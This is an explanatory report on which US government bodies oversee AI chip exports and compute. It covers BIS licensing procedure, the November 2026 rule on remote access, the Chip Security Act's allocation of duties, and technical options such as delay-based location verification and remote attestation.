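# Which government bodies should oversee AI chips and computing power

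## What is there to oversee, and what work does it give a government?

AI chips are high-performance processors that data centres use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. People in the field call the computing power of these chips "compute", whether the user owns the chips or rents time on them. Governments now restrict who may buy the most advanced chips. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for this. BIS is the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which also have military uses. BIS imposed sweeping restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022 and has revised them several times since.

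Those controls first covered chip sales. They now also cover rented compute, and Congress is close to requiring security functions for the chips themselves, such as verifying a chip's location. An export licensing office does not ordinarily write engineering standards or manage cryptographic keys, so each extension reopens the question of which body should do the work.

### Why governments can regulate chips at all

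AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are hard to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for regulating them on that difference. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, officials can count them and measure their performance, and very few firms make them.

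Few companies and plants are involved in making advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia in chip design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in the machines that manufacturers need. Fewer than two dozen plants in the world made advanced chips in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). High-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced that year, so a well-drafted rule can avoid affecting phones and cars.

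Sastry and colleagues list several weaknesses in the case: better algorithms get more out of less compute, some dangerous specialised models need little of it, and controls give people a reason to evade them. Chips also become much harder to count once they have left the seller. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a think-tank working paper, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. According to the paper, neither exporters nor Commerce officials had any reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export.

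### Sales, rentals and built-in functions

Officials can examine the shipment, buyer and destination of a sale and decide whether to allow it before the goods leave. BIS lists the controlled chips and servers under the numbers 3A090 and 4A090. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds licence requirements, with exceptions, for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Oversight is harder further down the supply chain. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, but others buy through server builders, distributors and scattered resellers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for what resellers do only if they had "knowledge" of a planned diversion, which means moving a chip to a place, user or use that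 its licence does not allow.

A Chinese company can train a model on rented processors in Malaysia without moving a chip across a border. Such remote access supplied an estimated 24% of China's AI compute, according to an Institute for Progress figure in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The November rule covers these rentals through chip licensing. A data centre anywhere in the world needs licensed chips if it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. TechCrunch calculated that this is roughly the output of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). To oversee these rentals, a government must know who a data centre's customers are and who owns them for as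 long as the rental lasts.

Built-in functions are part of a chip's design, so somebody must specify what the chip has to be able to do. The chip then produces readings throughout its working life. Congress has treated the three objects of oversight separately. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists the AI Overwatch Act for export decisions, the Remote Access Security Act for rentals and the Chip Security Act for tracking. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for the annual defence bill by 4 December 2026, but that it was not yet law.

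The separation matters because overseeing one object successfully can leave another without oversight. For example, a chip in Malaysia will pass every location check even if a Chinese firm is renting it remotely.

### Location verification

GPS is the obvious tool and a poor one. A smuggler can fake the signal, and it often fails to get through data-centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay. It is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, which is the trade that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended in 2024. The procedure runs as follows:

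1. An operator places "landmark" servers at known sites.
2. A landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge.
3. The chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.
5. Software converts the delay into a maximum distance. Circles around several landmarks overlap in the region where the chip must be.

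Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or some 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the server sends the challenge, the signal covered at most 200 km there and back, so the chip is within about 100 km of the server. A round trip of *r* milliseconds puts the chip within about 100 × *r* km. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2026) uses the same bound to detect false location claims on the internet.

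Now suppose that an export licence places a chip in Singapore and the landmark there receives a reply after 40 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km, which includes Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. But internet traffic seldom follows a straight line, and queues at routers delay it, so a chip that never moved could produce the same reading as a smuggled one. Only a short delay proves that a chip is near a landmark, so evidence against the owner would be a short delay to a landmark somewhere else. A reply to Hong Kong in 5 milliseconds, for example, would put the chip within 500 km of that city.

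Studies also assume different signal speeds. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) caps the speed at four-ninths of the speed of light to allow for detours and queues, which shrinks the circle to about 67 km per millisecond. *Reactive Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* cites evidence that this tighter limit fails on 0.04% of measured paths, and uses the looser one. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), a test on rented cloud processors narrowed a machine's position only to a continent. It also wrongly accepted one location in northern Europe until other network evidence ruled it out, and one of the 169 probes that responded reported a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place.

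So somebody has to judge the reading. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule it out. That rule is easy to administer but hard on an honest owner with a bad connection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an anomaly should trigger a video check or a visit. This seems the better use of such rough evidence, though it requires inspectors.

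Owners can also cheat. An owner with a private cable can return replies faster than ordinary traffic would allow, so a formula calibrated on ordinary traffic will place the chip nearer than it is. An owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto another chip at the approved site. The method also cannot locate chips while they sit in crates or warehouses.

Avellar and Grunewald report a rudimentary prototype on the H100 and estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, estimates location from communication delays to the company's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers install themselves. On 30 November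 2026, the company said it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 processors.

In March, the industry's trade association had called the Chip Security Act's requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The software clearly works for customers who cooperate, but it is less clear whether it would resist a determined owner. Ansari rates the software method as near-term and strongly tamper-resistant versions as still needing research.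 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that the H100's defence against roll-back, in which an owner reinstalls older firmware, is probably too weak and that new chips could be necessary.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. As Nvidia describes it for Fleet Intelligence, a small program on the server collects measurements from the chip, which signs them with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The program sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values that the company generated when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

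This is the most mature of the four controls, and customers can use it today on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence does not offer it on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although Ansari notes that the H100 has the hardware for signed reports. Proof of what a large cluster is computing is not yet possible. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that the protected mode it requires did not yet extend across many chips at once, while leading developers train on thousands. A government that relies on the present service also relies on Nvidia, which both makes the chips and checks their reports.

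### Operating licences

An export licence is a government permit. An operating licence is a digital key that the chip itself reads, and without a valid one the chip stops or slows down. O'Gara and colleagues break the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle:

1. The issuer writes a licence for a set amount of work, adds the chip's identity number and a serial number, and signs it with a private key.
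2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter. It rejects a licence meant for another chip or one with an old serial number.
3. The meter counts the work, for instance in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the throttle cuts performance until a new licence arrives. One design that Ansari cites drops the chip to 1% of its normal speed.

Intel already sells a similar product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features for a fee, but it does not have to withstand laboratory attacks by a foreign state. Ansari classes secure metering and hardware off-switches as needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. Chip space is not the obstacle, since the 10,000 tiny security blocks in one proposal would take up less than 1% of an H100.

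The Chip Security Act does not require any of this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the Act's text rules out reading it as requiring a "kill switch". However, Foster plans a bill for next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before they connect.

### Tamper evidence

The other three controls fail if the owner can open the hardware and change it unnoticed. A tamper-proof chip would resist every attack, but nobody can promise that against a state with time and physical access. Tamper evidence is a lower standard, which requires only that interference leave a trace that an inspector or a remote check will find. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard and compares it with the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors use cameras in containers that show whether anyone has opened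 them.

In the more ambitious designs, a sealed enclosure surrounds the AI chip and a guard processor. If sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys or blows microscopic fuses. A chip without its keys cannot sign a valid reply, so the next attestation fails and the break-in can be detected remotely. Hardware secure enough for this does not exist, and its proposers say that high physical security "could take several years".

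Seals, serial-number labels and site visits are available now but have known weaknesses. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the 2026 indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment that was already gone. Because stickers are easy to move, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors power up a sample of the equipment and request a cryptographic attestation.

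### The eight jobs

Sales, rentals and on-chip controls together leave a government with eight jobs.

1. Choose the chips covered. Performance thresholds go out of date, and some buyers have linked gaming processors together for AI training.
2. Write the technical standard. It has to fix such things as the assumed signal speed, the number of landmarks, the frequency of checks and the treatment of a missing reply.
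3. Test designs. Testers attack sample chips to find out whether an owner could extract a key, reset a meter or reinstall old firmware.
4. License exports. Officials weigh the buyer, the destination and the use, and may attach conditions such as inspections. The November rule extends this work to data centres with Chinese customers.
5. Receive the data. Location readings and inventories reveal who has how much compute, which is commercially sensitive and of interest to foreign spies. At present much of it goes to Nvidia first.
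6. Hold the keys. Whoever controls the signing key for operating licences can shut down other people's chips, possibly in other countries, and disputes over keys and back doors start here.
7. Investigate and punish. BIS can impose civil penalties on its own. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which must secure an indictment and often an extradition.
8. Negotiate with allies. Tracing a chip through a foreign reseller takes access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad, and neither is practical without the other government's help.

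Some of these jobs conflict. An office that wants to promote exports has a reason to write a lenient standard, and an investigator will want more data than a customer is happy to give. The main dispute in this field is whether such conflicts call for separate agencies or for one agency with the authority to settle them.

### Consultation, coordination and concurrence

A law can give a job to one agency and still give others a say, and a single word decides how much.

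Officials who must consult other agencies can still reject their advice. A text that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June provides for an assessment of possible chip security mechanisms "in consultation with the heads of other relevant Federal departments and agencies". If the Defense Department replied that a mechanism was too weak, the officials in charge would have to hear the objection but could still recommend the mechanism.

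Coordination, the vaguest of the three, requires agencies to align their actions. In a smuggling case, for example, BIS may pursue a civil penalty while the Justice Department prepares criminal charges, and neither needs the other's permission. But an early penalty could warn a suspect, so the two have to share files and agree on timing. If a statute only requires agencies to act "in coordination with" each other, it doesn't establish who prevails when they disagree, and the dispute then usually goes to the White House.

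A law that requires an official's concurrence gives that official a veto. If the Commerce Department could issue a location standard only "with the concurrence of the Secretary of Defense", the standard would have to wait until the Secretary agreed, even if that took years and Commerce thought it was urgent. Engineers have proposed building the same rule into hardware. In one scheme that Ansari describes, every government in a defined group would have to approve a chip's operating licence, so a single refusal would leave the chip without one.

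## Who oversees AI chips and compute in the United States now?

BIS has most of the legal responsibility for overseeing AI chips and compute. It issues the export rules for AI chips and grants or refuses licence applications. The Defense, Energy and State Departments review those applications and can take a disagreement as far as the President. But other bodies sometimes make the decisions that BIS issues. In November 2026 BIS published a far-reaching chip rule and announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for security policy, had written it.

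### One application, from filing to decision

Since 19 November 2026, an American server maker has needed a licence to sell machines containing 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a Malaysian data-centre company. The seller applies to BIS, which runs the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States, the seller would not need a licence but would have to report the sale to BIS.

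The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications for Malaysia case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), officials consider the effect on national security and foreign policy, the strength of Malaysia's own export controls, and how well Malaysia works with BIS on enforcement.

Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in 1995, determines which other agencies review the application and how long they have. BIS must decide an application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it. Section 750.4 of the regulations sets out the same steps for exporters. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit office, describes how the procedure applies to chips.

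| Stage | Who takes part | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | BIS | BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 days |
| Department review | Defense, Energy, State | Each recommends approval or refusal | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | The chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
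| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The President | The President | 5 days to appeal |

The limits add up to 90 days. Time that officials spend checking a buyer abroad or waiting for assurances from a foreign government doesn't count, so a difficult case can take longer.

If a department makes no recommendation within its 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair considers their recommendations but decides alone, and can approve the sale even if Defense, Energy and State all recommend refusal.

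A department can appeal only if a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, signs the appeal. An appeal to the Review Board needs the signature of the department's head. A Pentagon analyst who opposes a sale must therefore persuade senior officials that it is worth appealing. This probably ends many disputes early, with the chair's decision left in place. Commerce chairs the Advisory Committee and the bodies above it but has only one of the four votes, so the other departments can outvote it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies have seats but no votes.

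If Defense distrusts the Malaysian buyer and every stage takes the maximum time allowed, BIS refers the application on day 9, and Defense recommends refusal on day 39. The chair approves the sale on day 53, on the condition that inspectors can visit. Defense appeals on day 58 and loses three votes to one on day 69. If the Defense Secretary appeals again on day 74, the four secretaries must vote by day 85, and a final appeal reaches the President on day 90. The 90-day limit covers the referral but does not bind the President.

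The other departments can therefore force a vote, which is more than a right to be consulted. But none of them can block a sale alone, so they do not have concurrence. To stop this sale, Defense needs two more votes or a decision by the President.

### The policy behind the vote

The committees follow BIS's published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials assume they will refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. In case-by-case review, they start without that assumption. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

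The text filed with the Federal Register sets three conditions for those chips. Filling an order must not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to American customers for use in the United States.

The same officials could easily decide differently on the same chip before and after that change. Whoever writes the review policy can affect thousands of sales, far more than a committee that votes on one sale at a time.

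Licence exceptions let companies export some chips without applying for a licence. In October 2023, BIS created one for certain chips going to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A company notifies BIS and learns within 25 days whether it may export without a licence. Under another exception, for specified chips not designed or marketed for data centres, a company did not have to notify BIS.

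GAO reports that companies had submitted 66 applications through the notification channel by the time of its audit. It does not give a total for chip licences, an average processing time or the share of cases that departments escalated. The last figure would be the most useful, since it would show how often the other departments contest BIS's view. GAO also did not assess whether the chip rules were achieving their objectives.

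### The other agencies

Controlling advanced chips involves more than licensing. GAO lists the roles of seven departments, and the main roles are as follows.

| Job | Who holds the legal power | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Issue chip export rules | Commerce, through BIS | Six other departments review drafts |
| Grant or refuse licences | Commerce, through BIS | Defense, Energy and State |
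| Put foreign companies on the Entity List | A committee of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State | Treasury, without a vote |
| Stop illegal shipments at the border | Homeland Security and Commerce | Other departments share information |
| Check buyers abroad and impose civil penalties | Commerce | Other departments share information |
| Prosecute crimes | Justice | Commerce and Homeland Security investigate |

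Homeland Security has customs officers at ports and airports who can seize shipments that BIS knows about only from paperwork. Investigators from Homeland Security, Commerce and Justice all work on smuggling cases. In February 2023 the government set up a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to bring these investigations together. Its members come from four departments, each of which kept its own powers.

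Energy Department officials with expertise in advanced semiconductors gave BIS technical help when it drafted its 2022 and 2023 chip rules. Neither NIST, the measurement and standards body inside Commerce, nor the intelligence agencies can vote on licences, though the intelligence agencies can supply evidence about a buyer that no exporter would have.

Treasury has little formal power over chip exports. It comments on draft rules but does not vote on export licences. The Entity List names foreign companies that face extra licence requirements, and Treasury joins the committee that runs it only "where appropriate", without a vote. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

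Agencies can push for a listing without having a vote on it, as a 2026 dispute shows. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had for months supported listing Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of diverting chips to China. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips* relays his account from the South China Morning Post. Of those four bodies, only Defense and State vote on the committee, and their two votes out of four do not make a majority.

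### How much compute triggers the November rule

BIS filed the rule on rented compute for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for restricted companies. These are companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, and their subsidiaries elsewhere.

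TPP measures a chip's peak speed and allows for the length of the numbers it works on. The calculation multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP for one chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA cites TechCrunch's estimate of 750 chips, which corresponds to a rounded figure of 16,000 TPP per chip. The H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but each operation counts for half as much, so its TPP is the same. A chip with twice the H100's TPP would reach the threshold at about 380 chips.

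The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies receive. A data centre can own 10,000 H100 chips and need no licence under this provision if it rents only 500 of them to a Chinese company, because 500 chips at 15,840 TPP each provide 7.92 million TPP. If it also rents 300 to a second, unrelated Chinese company, the two together receive about 12.67 million TPP. The data centre would then need a licence only if the operator must add the two customers together, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether it must.

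Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites that share resources and work over a network as one system. The rule also covers indirect customers, so a Singaporean firm that rents 1,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese company can trigger the requirement.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order. The two limits measure different things, since the old one applied to chips that a buyer acquired and the new one applies to computing power that restricted companies can use. Still, 758 chips is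 far fewer than the thousands that leading developers use for training, so the rule will affect ordinary commercial customers as well as the largest laboratories.

### The work this gives BIS

BIS has to carry out the rule, whoever wrote it. Its new tasks include:

- deciding, case by case, on licences for chips going to data centres above the threshold, anywhere in the world
- licensing covered shipments to Malaysia and the other newly controlled countries
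- licensing data centres that already provide this much compute to restricted companies
- receiving monthly reports on sales to American-owned buyers in five of those countries
- handling filings from suppliers that use the exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content
- warning individual companies that a particular transaction needs a licence
- watching for countries that tolerate evasion and, if necessary, adding more destinations.

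The monthly reports may become one of the government's better records of where new chips go. Suppliers must report the parties to each sale, their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The reports cover only the sale, so BIS will need other evidence to learn whether the chips later moved or who rents them.

The rule relies on suppliers for that evidence. They must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the rule treats the supplier as knowing that a prohibited use is planned, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to add audit and termination rights to their contracts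 and to track the compute that each group of customers receives. Private companies will therefore do much of the daily checking, and BIS will have to decide whether they did it properly.

An operator of an existing data centre above the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after publication, if it wants to continue serving restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that applying by then is not enough. The interagency procedure allows 90 days before a contested case reaches the President, so an operator that applied on the first day could miss the deadline because two departments disagreed. It would then "face future export restrictions".

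BIS will also have to clarify parts of the rule. The provision for existing data centres applies to those that supply "significant" compute but does not define the word. Katten also found that the rule exempts recommender systems, but its preamble gives operators that serve them 90 days before they need a licence.

### Can BIS regulate a rental?

The legal basis for this is debatable. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider does not ship or transmit a controlled item to the user. It had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access but has not passed. WilmerHale takes that request as a sign that BIS thought it needed a change in the law.

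The argument in BIS's favour is that it is still regulating American chips, and that renting them out is a change in how they are used. Its regulations define a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. Under the November rule, an operator that begins renting chips to a Chinese company above the threshold has changed the chips' end use, so it needs permission for a transfer even though no chip has moved.

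The opposing argument is that the chips, the building and the operator stay the same and the customer buys only a service. This objection is strongest for data centres that were serving Chinese companies before the rule, since they have not changed anything. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for these data centres would lift.

An older control requires a licence to export advanced chips "for" a company headquartered in China. Holland & Knight report that BIS now reads "for" to cover a restricted company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's compute, and maintains that the word always meant this. BIS wants companies in violation to disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster describe assertions of this kind as significant but contestable.

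Companies have fewer ways to challenge BIS's export controls in court than they have with most agencies' rules. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's export-control functions from the judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal rules. A company could still argue that BIS has exceeded the powers Congress gave it. For now, most will probably apply for a licence instead, so BIS's interpretation of the rules will apply in practice.

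### Who wrote the rule

The White House has been involved in chip controls since at least 2022. According to GAO, BIS began drafting its first major chip rule that spring, using public comments from 2018 and information it had received from the NSC in January. In September, the National Security Advisor announced that the United States would seek as large a lead as possible in certain key technologies. BIS later described this announcement as a preview of the rule, which was issued in October. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, reviewed the draft and sent it to other departments for comment.

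In that process, the White House set the direction, the departments commented, and BIS drafted. By contrast, BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the NSC. The rule still appeared in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, and it amended BIS's regulations.

UA.News reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called it unprecedented for BIS to distance itself in this way and suggested that coordination between the departments on export controls may have broken down. WilmerHale also saw evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule.

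Two other reports appear to differ on who is writing the rule. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* describes a small group within the administration working on it. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, reports that Commerce is completing the rule and suggests that this could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have worked on an earlier version and then lost control of the text, though neither report establishes that.

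BIS also has a stake in who is seen as the rule's author. It made the statement while the Commerce and Treasury secretaries were openly at odds, and an agency that expects complaints about a rule has a reason to say someone else wrote it. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the preamble, which is part of the official document, also identifies Treasury and the NSC as the drafters. The claim therefore doesn't rest on the press office alone, and it is reasonable to accept that Treasury and the NSC controlled the final wording.

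There is little evidence that outside drafting caused the rule's gaps. Companies told GAO that BIS's own chip rules of 2022 and 2023 were also unclear, and so complex that two engineers could read the same provision in completely different ways.

The exporter still needs a licence from BIS for the Malaysian sale, whoever wrote the rule, and applying to Treasury would have no effect. But the statement about authorship changes where a company or a foreign government would go to influence the next rule. It also makes it harder for Congress to hold anyone responsible, because BIS can say it did not write the rule and Treasury can say it did not issue it.

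### The executive order and the Super Intelligence Force

Treasury had already gained other work on AI that year under Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the order's tasks by agency. Treasury leads a clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber threats and a voluntary scheme for companies to disclose their models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects government systems, leads classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations. NIST takes part in the disclosure scheme.

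None of the listed tasks concerns chip exports or chip security. The order gave Treasury a larger role in AI policy five months before the remote-access rule, but it did not give Treasury the power to license chips.

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued three days later, deals more directly with compute. It directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on data centre security. The Congressional Research Service expects this could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. If these agencies find that a data centre is easy to break into, they can advise the operator. They could also share the finding with BIS, which could consider it in a licence decision.

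In October 2026 the President named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. The administration uses "super intelligence" for what most people call artificial intelligence. Clayton's appointment did not move chip licensing out of BIS, since applicants still apply there under the rule that took effect six weeks later. His influence over compute will depend on how far the President supports him in disputes between departments. The President also makes the final decision on a contested licence and can change the appeals procedure, because an executive order sets it.

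## Whom does the Chip Security Act put in charge?

The Chip Security Act would put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of verifying that exported AI chips have not been smuggled, with other departments advising. Commerce would have more control over this verification than over contested export licences, where Defense, Energy and State can outvote it. But the Act names nobody to write a technical standard, test the checks or hold the cryptographic keys, so the Secretary would have to find someone to do this.

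By 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final defence bill that was expected to contain the Act. Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that the chip measures in the package "underwent minimal changes". This comparison uses the earlier texts, and the final wording may differ.

### Who does what in each version

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the Senate on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) with seven co-sponsors from both parties, including Bill Foster. Huizenga's text is nearly the same as Cotton's but gives the Defense Department no role. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a much longer version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), for the House defence bill.

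| Job | Senate bill, May 2025 | House bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the requirement | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, consulting State, Defense and Energy |
| Assess further mechanisms | Commerce, in coordination with Defense | Commerce | Commerce, consulting State, Defense, Energy, other agencies and the public |
| Receive reports of diversion | The head of BIS | The head of BIS | BIS, if Commerce chooses to require reports |
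| Enforce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce, with the penalties of the 2018 export control law |
| Report to Congress | Commerce, with Defense on further mechanisms | Commerce | Commerce |
| Waive the requirement | No provision | No provision | Commerce, consulting State, Defense and Energy |

The June text gives Defense a say in more decisions than the Senate bill did, but a weaker one. The Senate bill required Defense to coordinate with Commerce on the later assessment, which left open who would prevail in a disagreement. The June text only requires Commerce to hear Defense's views. If Commerce decided that yearly inventories were enough for data centres in Malaysia and Defense wanted electronic location checks, Commerce would have to listen but could then go ahead with inventories. Disputes over licence applications can be appealed up to the President. The Act creates no equivalent procedure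 for this rule, though Defense could still complain to the White House.

The June text also widens Commerce's power to demand information. The 2025 bills covered companies that held an export licence or similar authorisation. The June text covers anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security of a chip that is going abroad. That would let Commerce question a reseller that never applied for a licence.

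"The Secretary" in these texts means the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees both BIS and NIST. The June text mentions BIS only as the office that receives reports of failed checks. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that BIS would run the scheme. It estimates that the extra work would require ten full-time employees and cost $12 million over 2026–2031. The staff would write regulations, process applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

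Ten employees at an average of $240,000 cost $2.4 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald's lowest estimate for a network of landmark servers was $2.5 million a year, so the budget estimate leaves no money for BIS to run one. Either the companies would pay for the servers or Congress would have to provide more money.

### How the requirement loosened

The bills of May 2025 required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days. Huizenga's draft amendment to that year's defence bill, dated 29 August, extended the deadline to a year and let Commerce accept site audits or company certifications instead of an electronic check (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, U.S. Congress, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's main clauses and compares them with the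 original.

| Provision | May 2025 | August 2025 draft | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within 1 year | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Method | Location verification on the chip or product | Audits, certifications, pings or another method | Audits, pings or other methods | Audits, attestations, pings or another method |
| Reports of diversion | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional |
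| Assessment of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
| Adopting further mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Mandatory if Commerce identifies any | Optional | Optional |

Under the June text, a company may never need a "ping", the exchange between a landmark server and a chip that shows the chip's maximum distance from the server. An American cloud provider that runs its own data centre abroad could instead periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for, if it certifies that it keeps secure control of them from operation and repair through to disposal. Commerce may also set different methods for different regions and companies, so it could accept an attestation from a large American provider in Japan and require pings from a small reseller's customer in Thailand.

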